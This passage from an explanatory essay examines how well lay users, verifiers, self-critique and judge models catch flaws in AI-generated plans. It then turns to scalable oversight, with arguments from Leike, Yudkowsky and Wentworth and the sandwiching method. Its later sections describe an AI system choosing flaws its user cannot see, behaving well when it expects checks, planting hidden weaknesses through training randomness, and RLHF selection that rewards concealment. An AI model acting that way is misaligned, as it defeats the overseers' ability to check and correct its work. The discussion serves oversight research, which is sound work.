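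The students could not revise an instruction after submitting it, so the thesis measured how well beginners give instructions and provides little evidence of how well they criticise a plan. Letting them revise might have helped more here than in most settings, because the software drew the planned route on the map, where anyone could see whether it passed through an obstacle.

### Who does the planning

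The students who wrote out a route had done much of the planning themselves. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) warns that this makes the critique loop hard to evaluate. If a person keeps pointing out flaws until a plan works, the success may reflect the person's planning ability more than the model's. The paper compares this problem to the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues from its questioner.

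The same problem affects anyone who tries to learn from a successful series of critiques. An electrician who gets a sound wiring plan from a chat model after four rounds of criticism might conclude that four rounds are enough. A customer making the same request lacks the electrician's knowledge, so she can't expect four rounds to produce the same result.

Valmeekam and colleagues also ran an early experiment on whether a model's plan helps people. The task was to rearrange coloured blocks into a required stack, moving one block at a time. It suited lay users because the instructions contained everything they needed to know. In a preliminary test, 39 of 50 people produced a working plan on their own. Their problems came from a set of 600, of which GPT-4 solved only about a third.

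In the main comparison, 39 of the 49 people who planned alone succeeded, compared with 33 of the 48 who saw a plan suggested by GPT-4. The difference was not significant (p = 0.22), and the suggestions did not change the time people took or the effort they reported. Three people accepted a wrong suggestion, and two of them submitted it as their own plan.

The three mistakes alone don't give a miss rate, which depends on how many of the 48 participants saw a wrong suggestion. The experiment also had no critique loop, since participants could use or ignore GPT-4's suggestion but could not ask for changes. The study is now mainly of historical interest because today's models are far better at such puzzles, and a person with a newer model might do best by accepting every suggestion.

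### Telling a robot what to change

People seem able to get the changes they want when they can describe them. *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025) had users correct a robot's plans in ordinary language and counted how many rounds each person needed to get the version they wanted. One user changed a plan for pouring from a jug because there was less water in it, and another changed how the robot handled a sponge on a tray.

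Users rated the model's changes as satisfactory for 20 of their 24 requests, which is a good result for people correcting a robot without programming it. They rated the changes for the other four as only partly satisfying. In those four, the model sometimes made only some of the requested changes and sometimes added changes nobody had asked for.

This study is the closest in this section to everyday use of the critique loop, because people criticised a plan, saw a revision and could criticise it again. But it was small, and its ratings measured satisfaction, which may not reflect safety. A user can see whether the robot tilts the jug as she asked, though she may not notice that the new movement strains the robot's arm too much.

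The unrequested changes are partly a design problem. When an AMBIPOM user comments on selected steps, the model receives only those steps and a description of their inputs and outputs, so it can't change the rest. This protects steps the user has already checked, but a change to the selected steps can still create a problem elsewhere. For example, a heavier load may need a slower movement later.

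### Medical and programming studies

Studies in medicine show more clearly that a chatbot can help people who already know something about the subject. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial that randomly assigned 68 medical students to work with or without a language model. Students with the model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without it. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the shares were 85.3% and 0%.

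These are large benefits, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the students with the model were already better. But the participants were medical students, most of them near their eighth semester, rather than lay users. The difference between the groups also measures the benefit of having the model at all, so it doesn't show whether the students found errors in its answers or whether criticising an answer made the next one better.

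Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied medical advice for people without medical training in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They randomised the study and registered it in advance, which makes it harder to adjust the analysis to fit the results. A trial that compares people with and without a chatbot tests the effect of using one. To test whether patients' criticism improves the advice, researchers would also have to record the chatbot's first answer, let patients criticise it and ask doctors to compare the first version with the last. Without that comparison, good final advice may just mean that the first answer was good.

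The programming studies described earlier also can't isolate the effect of criticism. Nobody randomly assigned the novices in Anthropic's records of Claude Code sessions to criticise the code or leave it alone, and *Looks Fine to Me* tested only inspection. A useful trial would give novices the same faulty program, let half of them request changes over several rounds, and have security experts examine every final version.

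### When a lay user's correction works

A person's corrections can fail in two ways, because she can leave a flawed plan flawed or break a sound one. Let p be the share of first drafts that are flawed, r the chance that her changes repair a flawed plan, and s the chance that they break a sound one. The share of sound plans after she has made her changes is

(1 − p)(1 − s) + p·r

This is higher than the original share, 1 − p, only if

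p > s / (r + s)

Suppose a fairly skilled user repairs 60% of flawed plans and breaks 5% of sound ones. Her changes help only if more than about 8% of first drafts are flawed. In the AMBIPOM tests, 14% of GPT-4o-mini's plans were flawed, compared with 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's. She would therefore raise the share of sound plans from 86% to about 90% with GPT-4o-mini, but lower it from 97.5% to about 94% with GPT-5-mini.

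Users therefore need to edit more carefully as models improve. In He and colleagues' study, participants working with a weak model made perfect plans worse, and people using a strong model will see perfect plans more often. However, the formula treats all flaws as equally serious. A user who fixes a few dangerous plans but introduces several harmless mistakes may still be better off. A current model might also warn the user about a bad edit, for instance that it would leave the Thursday morning alarm on. The agent in the study gave no such warning.

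Lay users have a clear advantage when the correction concerns their own wishes. A traveller knows best whether she wants to see the deer park. Her preference can't be mistaken in the way a belief about fuses can, so a change that follows it correctly makes the plan fit her better. Lay users also have an advantage with facts they know but the model hasn't been given, such as how much water is in the jug or which drugs they already take.

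A lay user can also correct an error only if it shows in something she can inspect. The wrong itinerary and the route through an obstacle were visible before anyone acted on them, and describing the problem was enough to make clear what should change. The currency plan was harder to check because users had to know how the agent would interpret a step. The error in the 30-ampere fuse plan stays hidden even if the user watches the plan succeed.

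A user's request often involves both a preference and facts the user doesn't know. For example, a woman may reasonably tell a model that she dislikes taking tablets with breakfast, and she knows her own preference best. If the model moves the tablets to bedtime, she can confirm that the new plan does what she asked, but whether it is safe depends on the drug, so the change has to be checked with a pharmacist or against the leaflet in the packet.

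## Checking plans with solvers, tests and other models

A computer program called a verifier can provide an outside check on some plans by comparing them with conditions that someone has stated. The verifier may be a solver, which works out whether logical conditions hold, or a suite of tests.

### Following a plan step by step

Most verifiers can't check a plan in ordinary prose, so researchers write planning tasks in a formal language, usually the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). PDDL describes a situation as a list of facts. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it adds or removes.

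The verifier starts with the facts that are true at the beginning. For each step, it checks that all the preconditions are on the list, then updates the list with the effects. After the last step, it checks that the goal is on the list. If s is the list of facts before an action a, the rules are:

Action a is allowed if pre(a) ⊆ s

New list = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Here pre(a) is the set of preconditions, del(a) is the set of facts the action removes, and add(a) is the set of facts it adds. The symbol ⊆ means every precondition is on the list.

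Suppose the woman with the heater has a blown fuse and a new 30-ampere one to replace it. Her goal is to have the heater and the hair dryer running. At the start, the main switch is on. A model proposes three steps:

| Step | Preconditions | Met? | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Turn off the main switch | The switch is on | Yes | The switch is off |
| 2. Change the fuse | The switch is off, and she has a new fuse | Yes | The panel has a working fuse |
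| 3. Run both appliances | The switch is on, and the panel has a working fuse | No, the switch is off | |

The verifier rejects the plan at the third step and reports the unmet precondition. The first step turned the power off, and no later step turned it back on. If the model adds a step that restores power before the last step, the plan passes.

Most people would notice this mistake themselves, but few would notice a similar one in a plan with hundreds of steps, where the same procedure still works. Checking a plan is also much easier than finding one, because the verifier follows a single sequence of actions, while a planner (a program that finds plans) may have to search through an enormous number of them.

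### How often models plan correctly without help

Models need a verifier less if their plans are nearly always right. In 2023, GPT-4 solved only about a third of Valmeekam and colleagues' block puzzles. Newer models do far better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models on 360 new tasks of eight kinds, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. The largest tasks needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models used no other software, and the researchers checked every plan with VAL, a standard verifier for PDDL.

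In a second version of the tasks, the researchers replaced all the names with random strings, so that a model couldn't use the meaning of words like "truck". The table shows how many tasks each model solved. The last row shows the results for a conventional planner that won part of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

| | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
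| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the planner but failed on nearly a third of them. It solved all 45 tasks about collecting spanners and tightening nuts, but only 16 of the 45 about directing Mars rovers.

A conventional planner that fails usually runs out of time or memory and returns nothing, while a model can return an invalid plan that looks complete. Corrêa and colleagues knew which 245 plans were right because they had checked them with VAL, but a user without a verifier would not know which plans were right.

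Other recent results vary widely. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 600 block puzzles with disguised names. GPT-5.2 solved 6.2%, Claude 4.6 solved 60.5% and the open model GLM-5 solved 82.0%. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% on average across four sets of tasks, two of which also had disguised names.

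Part of this spread may come from the instructions. Corrêa and colleagues, for instance, gave each model two worked examples and a checklist of common mistakes. All of these tasks also include every relevant fact, which a request for a repair or a diet plan almost never does.

### When a model criticises its own plan

A model can also look for mistakes in its own plan. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. The model wrote a plan and then judged whether it was correct. If it found a mistake, it wrote another plan with its earlier attempts and criticisms in view. It stopped when it judged a plan correct or after ten rounds of criticism. In comparison runs, VAL judged the plans instead.

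The table shows the share of final plans that were correct.

| Tasks | First plan | After self-critique | After feedback from VAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to five blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Three to seven blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Package delivery | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Harder package delivery | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Blocks with disguised names | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |

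On some tasks, self-critique was nearly as good as the verifier. When the model criticised each plan five times and took a majority vote, its success rate on the smallest block puzzles rose to 89.3%. In earlier work with GPT-4 on the same kind of puzzle, self-critique had raised the success rate only from 40% to 55%, while a verifier had raised it to 87%.

Much of the improvement came from how the researchers asked for the critique. They gave the model the full list of preconditions and effects and told it to check each action in turn, as a verifier does, and write down the resulting state. On problems with three to seven blocks, this raised success from about 56% to 79.5%. When they left out the list and the procedure and just asked the model to reason carefully through the plan and evaluate it, success rose to only 57.5%.

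A user who types "check this carefully" is making the second kind of request. A written checklist helped Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar way on *RefineBench*. Self-critique seems to work best when the model has written rules to check against, but it then misses problems the rules don't cover.

The model's most common error in Bohnet and colleagues' self-critique experiments was approving a wrong plan, and it very rarely rejected a correct one. With three to seven blocks, 20.5% of the final plans were wrong after self-critique, compared with 7.3% after feedback from VAL. VAL had rejected every plan in that 7.3%, so a user would know not to carry them out, but would have no warning about the many wrong plans that the model had approved.

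### When another model is the judge

A second model may detect mistakes that the first one misses. Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, tested this on 100 records of people carrying out household tasks in a simulator. One model judged each sequence of actions and flagged steps to remove or add. Another model made the changes, and the judge then reviewed the revised sequence.

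The researchers compared the judge's flags with mistakes that people had marked. Recall is the share of real mistakes that the judge flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were real mistakes. The table shows the results after one round.

| Judge | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% |
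| Simple rules, no model | 22% | 71% |

Further rounds raised Gemini 2.5's recall to as much as 89%, with 99% precision, but didn't improve DeepSeek-R1's recall. The paper's summary reports "up to 90% recall and 100% precision", but no judge achieved both. GPT o4-mini reached 90% recall with only 80% precision, and DeepSeek-R1 had 100% precision but never found more than 68% of the mistakes.

A judge with good recall can still miss mistakes in a plan. If a plan has three mistakes and the judge has an independent 80% chance of finding each, it finds all three only about half the time. Of the sequences in this test, 96.5% stopped changing within three rounds. By then the judge had no more objections, but DeepSeek-R1 had still missed about a third of the mistakes.

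Some corrections also removed useful steps. When the goal was to set a dinner table, a judge flagged picking up a plate a second time as an error, although that step was necessary.

These results are weak evidence about safety, because many of the mistakes were harmless inefficiencies, such as picking up a remote control while cooking. The researchers also defined the best plan as the shortest one that reaches the goal. A judge that applied this standard strictly would delete precautions such as turning off the main switch, unless someone had made them preconditions.

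A judge that looks for specific mistakes still has an advantage over one that only chooses the better of two versions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that judges choosing between two versions often preferred the one that still had the mistake.

### Combining a model with a solver

A language model can also translate a plan into formal conditions and leave the logic to a solver. In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used this method to check what AI agents had done. The language model splits the user's request into conditions and extracts the relevant facts from the record of the agent's actions. It writes both in Dafny, a language for stating and proving properties of programs. The solver, Z3, then determines whether the facts meet all the conditions.

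In the paper's example, a user asks for a trip to Paris with a budget of $800 and says that if she flies, her hotel stay must start on the day she arrives. The agent books a $450 flight arriving on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay starting on 15 March. The total of $750 is within the budget, but the hotel stay starts a day too early, so the solver rejects the booking.

The example also shows how a translation can go wrong. The formal condition requires the hotel booking to start on or after the day of arrival, while the user asked for it to start on the day of arrival. A booking that started on 17 March would pass, and she would have no room on her first night. The solver would correctly prove that the plan meets the formal condition, but that condition is weaker than the one she gave.

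Zhou and colleagues then gave the solver's findings to the agents, which tried again for up to three rounds. The feedback included the formal conditions and an explanation of which ones the agent had violated. The table shows each agent's safety accuracy, the paper's measure of how safely the agent behaved.

| Agent's model | Before feedback | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 30.8% | 49.4% |
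| Qwen-14B | 34.3% | 74.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.7% | 99.8% |

Feedback from ordinary judge models helped less. Opus 4.5 reached 83.5% and 85.5% with the two best versions. Formal feedback identifies errors more precisely, but an agent still has to be able to act on it, and Qwen-7B remained below 50%.

The 99.8% figure doesn't mean that Opus 4.5 had become almost perfectly safe. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 itself, rather than people, set the paper's reference labels by voting on whether an agent had behaved safely. The feedback also listed the conditions an agent had broken, which makes those conditions easier to meet but doesn't reveal dangers missing from the list.

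Although FormalJudge uses mathematical proofs, its verdicts on the same safety benchmark agreed with the three-model vote only 72–84% of the time, depending on the agent, compared with 53–72% for a plain judge model. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes split a request into the wrong conditions or extracted the wrong facts. The solver doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so a persuasive one can't change its result, but it also can't correct facts that the language model got wrong.

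### Conditions that nobody wrote down

The corrected fuse plan was to turn off the power, change the fuse, restore the power and run both appliances. It passed the verifier even though it used a 30-ampere fuse, because none of the preconditions covered the wires in the wall.

An electrician could add the missing precondition that the fuse's rating must not exceed the wire's. The verifier would then need this wire's rating. If the model entered a guess of 30 amperes as a fact and the true rating was lower, the dangerous plan would pass again. A formal check can therefore approve an unsafe plan because a condition is missing or a fact is false, and the user gets the same result as for a safe plan.

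Solvers expose some omissions. Jiang and colleagues had a language model write the PDDL description of a task and a conventional planner find the plan. In one delivery task, the model left out the connection between two places, so the planner couldn't move the truck and found no plan. This failure helped the model identify and add the missing fact.

A missing safety condition makes more plans possible, so the planner finds one more easily and reports no failure. Similarly, the scanner in the SCAFFOLD-CEGIS experiments reported nothing when a model deleted an input check.

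### Users who state their own conditions

One solution is to let users write the conditions. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accepts them in ordinary language. The user marks each condition as hard, meaning the plan must never break it, or soft, meaning it is a preference. For a family trip to Venice, a hard condition might be that the children wear flotation devices when they swim, and a soft one might be a relaxed pace.

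The system handles hard constraints in four steps:

1. A small language model translates the constraint into linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for what must be true always, eventually or until something else happens. The swimming rule could be written G(swimming → flotation device), where G means "at every point in the plan".
2. The system translates the formula back into ordinary language, and the user confirms or deletes it.
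3. GPT-4 writes three plans and converts them into a formal description.
4. A model checker, a program that tests whether a described sequence of states obeys such formulas, lists the rules that each plan breaks.

A judge model rates each plan from one to five stars on how well it meets the soft constraints. The user then picks a plan, changes her constraints if she wants to and asks for a revision, which makes this a critique loop that includes a verifier.

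The paper reports 83% accuracy for the first translation. This figure measures how closely the text matched the researchers' own translations, not the share of rules that were correct. Many differences were only in wording, but some changed the meaning. For example, one participant required that the cook get a snack during the cooking, but the translation required only that the cook get a snack at some point.

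Twelve everyday users planned a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party with four versions of the system. They rated the full version as more useful, more satisfying and better performing than a version without separate constraints, and needed fewer rounds with it to fix broken constraints. Ratings didn't differ significantly between the full version and one with only soft constraints, but users again needed fewer rounds with the full version.

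Users expected the hard rules to work every time, and six of them were especially frustrated when the system misread a rule or missed a violation. The study measured their opinions and the number of rounds, but not whether the final plans were correct or safe.

Six professionals then used the system for tasks from their own work, such as scheduling a construction project. They had 3 to 32 years of experience, yet all six struggled to recall and enter the many hard rules their tasks required. They followed these rules so routinely that they no longer thought about them. The system's version of LTL also couldn't express some of their rules, such as a budget limit of $3,500, which led to failed checks.

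In U-Define, the user must notice when a constraint is missing. The model checker tests only the rules on the user's list and reports no violations if the plan follows them all, however short the list is. If experienced professionals forget rules they use all the time, the woman with the heater can't be expected to supply one about wire capacity that she has never heard. The check could also make her overconfident if she takes "no violations" to mean that the plan is safe.

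Five of the professionals suggested templates with common rules already filled in. A template written by electricians could include the rule about wire capacity, so the user wouldn't need to know it. Lee and colleagues recommend this approach but haven't tested it. Even a good template could miss a problem specific to one house, such as old wiring that a previous owner altered.

Users can also query a solver about a plan. In *A Natural Language Copilot for Interactive Plan Space Exploration*, Horn and Gnad connected a chat model to a solver that can determine, for example, whether a goal can still be reached without a certain action. Ten people, only one of whom had heard of automated planning, solved all 12 tasks about block puzzles through the chat. With the solver's own commands, they solved 9.5 on average and took almost three times as long.

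The chat model still made mistakes when it passed on the solver's results. It once reported a number that didn't match the solver's output, and when a user switched to German, it confused removing a restriction with adding one. Users could recover from these mistakes by asking a follow-up question. The study shows that a chat model can make a solver easier to use, but the researchers didn't test the chat model alone, so we can't tell how much the solver improved the answers.

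### Critiques for human reviewers

Most plans that people request have no formal description to check. A model can still list possible flaws in ordinary language for a person to judge. In 2022, OpenAI researchers trained models to critique summaries to help people find flaws they would otherwise miss.

OpenAI later applied the idea to computer code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that the company's 2024 critic models caught more bugs than unaided people. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also reported bugs that didn't exist, though a person working with a model reported fewer of these than the model alone.

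More recent systems can find many more flaws than human reviewers. *PRISM* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of scientific papers. The most thorough AI system found 64% of the critical flaws and 47% of the minor ones, while human reviewers found 31% and 25%. About 3.6% of the flaws that system reported were invented, compared with about 16.2% for another system. All the invented flaws were minor.

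Even when invented flaws are rare, a longer review is more likely to contain one. If each reported flaw has an independent 3.6% chance of being invented, a list of ten will contain at least one invented flaw about 31% of the time.

Reviewers that give a verdict on a whole piece of work can be too quick to reject it, unlike people who approve too readily. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that AI reviewers of hardware designs rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct designs. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict improved the results more than any other change. The paper also recommends checking a reviewer's explanations, especially if the reviewer often rejects designs.

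Such false alarms matter more as first drafts improve, as in the earlier example of a user inspecting GPT-5-mini's plans. If few drafts are faulty, a user who asked for a revision after every rejection would mostly change sound plans.

Running the reviewer several times and combining the results finds more flaws. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* reports that additional runs continued to help, with diminishing returns, but warns that the gain has to be weighed against false alarms.

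For a lay user, the main benefit of an AI critique is that it can reveal a hidden flaw. If a reviewing model points out that a 30-ampere fuse may be too large for the wiring, the woman has a specific question to ask an electrician. But the model could also invent an objection, such as that her 15-ampere fuse is too small for a modern home, and she might find it equally credible and abandon a safe plan. In a debate, another model would argue against the objection, but she would still have to decide which model was right.

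## Plans that exceed the critic's understanding

The woman with the heater can ask an electrician about a step she doubts, because an electrician understands the parts of the plan that she doesn't. A more capable system might produce a plan that no available expert understands, such as a recipe for a new drug. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods of supervising AI work that the supervisor couldn't judge unaided. They disagree about whether people can make plans they don't understand safe by criticising them.

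### Judging and producing

Jan Leike, who then led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment), made the optimistic case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). OpenAI planned to train models on human feedback, have models help people evaluate other models' work, and eventually hand much of the alignment research to models. The plan relies on the principle that "evaluation is easier than generation." If Leike is right, a person with an AI assistant can supervise an AI of similar ability, because the person has the easier job.

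Many everyday cases support Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation. A football spectator can tell who is winning without being able to play, and a shopper can compare phones she couldn't build. Checking a plan can also be much faster than finding one. Leike notes that model-written critiques had already helped people find 50% more flaws than they found without them.

His most interesting example is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Writing a paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the reviewers were right, since people with the same gap in their knowledge will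 miss the same flaw.

Leike accepts that the principle has exceptions. For example, signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Poor nutritional supplements sell well because buyers would need laboratory equipment to test them, so "they can only take the supplements and see how they feel". The woman with the heater is in the same position when she tests her new fuse by running both appliances.

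He adds two caveats that matter for plans. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to judge than honest work. Judging work may also no longer be easier than producing it when nobody can safely test it. If a program might be malicious, a reviewer has to find the flaw without running it, and writing a new program could be easier.

### Splitting a plan into checkable parts

A person may be able to judge the parts of a plan even if she can't judge the whole. In recursive reward modelling, the method Leike favours, models help a person evaluate work, and people evaluate that help separately, with further help if they need it. For the fuse plan, one assistant could find out how much current the wire can carry and another could add up what the appliances draw. The woman would then only have to compare two numbers. But the comparison protects her only if both numbers are right and somebody thought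 to ask about the wire.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives guarantees for a person checking a model's claims that depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person does the check incorrectly. Suppose a correctly done check passes a false claim 20% of the time, the person does 10% of checks incorrectly, and an incorrectly done check always passes the claim. A false claim then passes one check 28% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) and all of five independent checks about 0.2% of the time.

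Checking a plan repeatedly works only if the checks are independent. A critic who believes that any fuse that fits the socket is suitable could check a plan five times and approve an unsuitable fuse each time. Parts of a plan that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together, like a knife on a table and a child nearby.

Some steps may have no evidence that a person can check. Leike discusses a hypothetical AI that accurately predicts a drug's effects but can't explain its predictions. Human trials couldn't fully check those predictions, because they would miss side effects that develop very slowly. He would discard such work unless the model can supply evidence, even though the work may be correct. A lay user could adopt the same rule and leave out any step she can't confirm elsewhere. She would lose some good plans, and more of them as models learn things that people don't know.

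### Plans that nobody can check

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the most important plans will all be of this kind. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he considers an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is smarter than people in the field where they use it. His argument runs as follows:

1. The system considers options that people wouldn't think of.
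2. Its plans take effect through the real world, which people only partly understand.
3. The plans are valuable because they use facts that people don't have.
4. People therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out everything a plan will do.

In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes that people "cannot inspect an AGI's output to determine whether the consequences will be good". He argues that if people can foresee every effect of a plan, the system that made it is much weaker than they are in the plan's field.

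The third step is persuasive, but the conclusion is too strong for some outputs. A person or a simple program can check a mathematical proof line by line, even if no person could have found it. Leike gives a theorem-proving system as an example of an AI that would be useful and fairly safe. Plans for the physical world are harder to check, because a proof covers only the conditions that someone wrote down.

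Yudkowsky and Leike also have different goals. Yudkowsky asks about a "pivotal" plan, one decisive enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, and he believes people can't check any such plan. Leike wants a research assistant whose work people can evaluate and throw away if they aren't sure of it. Someone could agree with Yudkowsky about pivotal plans and still think people can safely use many smaller ones.

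*A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, a post Rob Bensinger wrote on behalf of Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, praises OpenAI for publishing its plan but disagrees with the plan itself. One reader replied that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach makes sense only if the plan is very unlikely to fail or if failures come with clear warnings. Whether either condition holds is also the main question about the critique loop, because a user can learn from a minor mistake but not from a catastrophic one.

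### Flaws that iteration can't reach

John Wentworth's objection applies even to systems no smarter than people. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he observes that engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and change it until it works. This fails when the problem is hidden: "If we can’t see the problem, we can’t iterate on it."

In his main example, someone asks a future model to design a cheap fusion generator that can power a house. The design works as promised, and people all over the world start using it. Nobody asked whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have said yes, but it had no reason to bring it up. The oversized fuse is a smaller example of the same problem, because that plan also reached its goal without anyone asking the important question.

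Wentworth argues that having an AI suggest the questions wouldn't solve this problem. He gives the example of a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. An AI could warn the lord that the powder will explode, but he doesn't know enough chemistry to judge the warning. He could test it only by following a procedure he doesn't understand and mixing explosives in his own yard. If a second AI told him that the procedure was a way of seeing distant places, he couldn't tell which AI was right, even if they argued in front of him.

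The lord's situation is extreme, since most lay users today can consult an expert, a reference book or a measuring instrument, and these can reveal a hidden flaw before it does harm. A hidden flaw can also come to light slowly. Wentworth gives the example of leaded petrol, whose harm became clear only after decades of widespread use. Iteration did eventually remove the lead, but too late for the people already exposed.

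Researchers can also deliberately create a small, harmless version of a dangerous problem and practise solving it. Yudkowsky accepts that this helps to the extent that they foresee which problems will arise later, but he doubts that they can foresee them all.

Another reply is that people won't have to supervise a much smarter system alone. In the discussion of *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* (2025), a commenter argues that current models are fairly smart and very well aligned, so people can use them to monitor the next generation. The monitors would then face the same difficulty, since they must recognise flaws in a stronger model's work. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in familiar situations and carefully improve it. Its author still thinks an attempt to build a superintelligence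 that accepts correction would probably fail.

### What selection does to hidden flaws

A simple calculation of which plans a user accepts shows how hidden flaws get through inspection. The earlier model of the loop was for the number of flaws in a single plan as it changed.

Suppose 60% of a model's drafts are sound, 30% have a visible flaw, and 10% have a flaw the user can't see. She rejects 90% of the visibly flawed drafts and accepts everything else.

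| Kind of draft | Out of 100 drafts | Accepted | Share of accepted plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60 | 60 | 82% |
| Visibly flawed | 30 | 3 | 4% |
| Subtly flawed | 10 | 10 | 14% |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 100% |

Her inspection helps a lot, since 82% of the plans she accepts are sound, compared with 60% of the drafts. But the share with subtle flaws also rises, from 10% of the drafts to 14% of the accepted plans. About three-quarters of the flawed plans she accepts have a subtle flaw, compared with a quarter of the flawed drafts.

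Asking for a new draft after each rejection doesn't improve these figures. She rejects 27% of drafts, so the chance that the plan she finally accepts is subtly flawed is

0.10 + 0.27 × 0.10 + 0.27² × 0.10 + … = 0.10 / (1 − 0.27) ≈ 14%

Even if she caught every visible flaw, 86% of the accepted plans would be sound and 14% would be subtly flawed, because there are six sound drafts for every subtly flawed one and she accepts both kinds. To change that ratio, she has to learn to see some of the subtle flaws. If she came to recognise half of them as easily as the visible ones, about 88% of the accepted plans would be sound.

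A real user asks for repairs instead of a new draft. But in Yen and colleagues' experiments, feedback from a critic who didn't know the requirements fixed about as many failures as a fresh attempt did, so treating a repair as a new draft may be a fair approximation for flaws the user knows nothing about.

Training on her choices makes the output look better than it is. Suppose the next model produces sound and flawed drafts in the same proportions as the plans she accepted. She would accept 96% of its drafts instead of 73%, even though a larger share of them would have subtle flaws. If the company repeated this training many times, the share with subtle flaws would level off at about 14%, as long as she is equally likely to accept sound and subtly flawed plans.

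The critic may prefer subtly flawed plans to sound ones, because precautions take time and money. Suppose she also rejects one in five sound plans for being inconvenient. Each round of training then multiplies the ratio of subtly flawed to sound plans by 1.25. After ten rounds, about 61% of the drafts would be subtly flawed, and hardly any would have a flaw she could see.

Wentworth compares RLHF to a software executive who pays developers for reducing error messages on his dashboard. The developers make the program fail silently, so the dashboard looks better while customers still have the same problems. This can happen without anyone planning or intending to hide the problems because, as he puts it, "selection pressure suffices".

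A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* raises the same objection to Leike's plan, that selecting research proposals that look promising also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer. Another commenter replies that nobody knows how big this problem is. The calculation supports both commenters, because the damage is limited if the reviewer merely overlooks subtle flaws but keeps growing if she prefers the plans that contain them.

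### A system that aims to pass inspection

Selection works on whatever flaws a model happens to produce, but a system trying to get a flawed plan approved would choose flaws that its user can't see. If it disguised all the flaws in the example, 40 of every 100 drafts would have subtle flaws and none would have visible ones. The user would accept all 100, so her inspection would not raise the share of sound plans above 60%.

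The two cases also need different remedies. If flaws occur without intent, experts can check a random sample of accepted plans, estimate how many are harmful and teach users what to look for. These measures are less reliable against a system that adapts, because it could use a flaw that users hadn't been taught to spot, or behave well whenever it expected an expert to check. Yudkowsky argues that a system that understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive people, so they can't determine from its behaviour whether it is deceptive.

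Leike recognises the danger too. He describes a malicious system that plants a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who had never heard of this trick would approve the training code.

### Sandwiching experiments

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, a way to test oversight methods before anyone depends on them. Non-experts do a task with a model's help, and researchers compare their results with those of experts who can judge the model's work. The experts don't help during the task, so the experiment imitates a situation in which nobody knows the answer, but the researchers can still find out who was right.

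A natural score is the share of the gap that the help closes:

(aided score − unaided score) / (expert score − unaided score)

If non-experts get 50% of answers right alone and 70% with help, and experts get 90%, the help closes half the gap.

In question-answering experiments by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people who discussed the questions with an unreliable chat model did better than the model alone and better than people without it. The result was encouraging, but the models are now very old, and answering a question is simpler than approving a plan with many steps.

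Sandwiching would suit household plans well. Lay users could criticise wiring plans with a model's help, and electricians could then count the dangerous plans among those the users accepted. The method can't directly test plans that no expert understands, because nobody could check the users' judgments. Researchers would also learn little about deception unless they gave the model a reason to mislead people.

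### Debate with human judges

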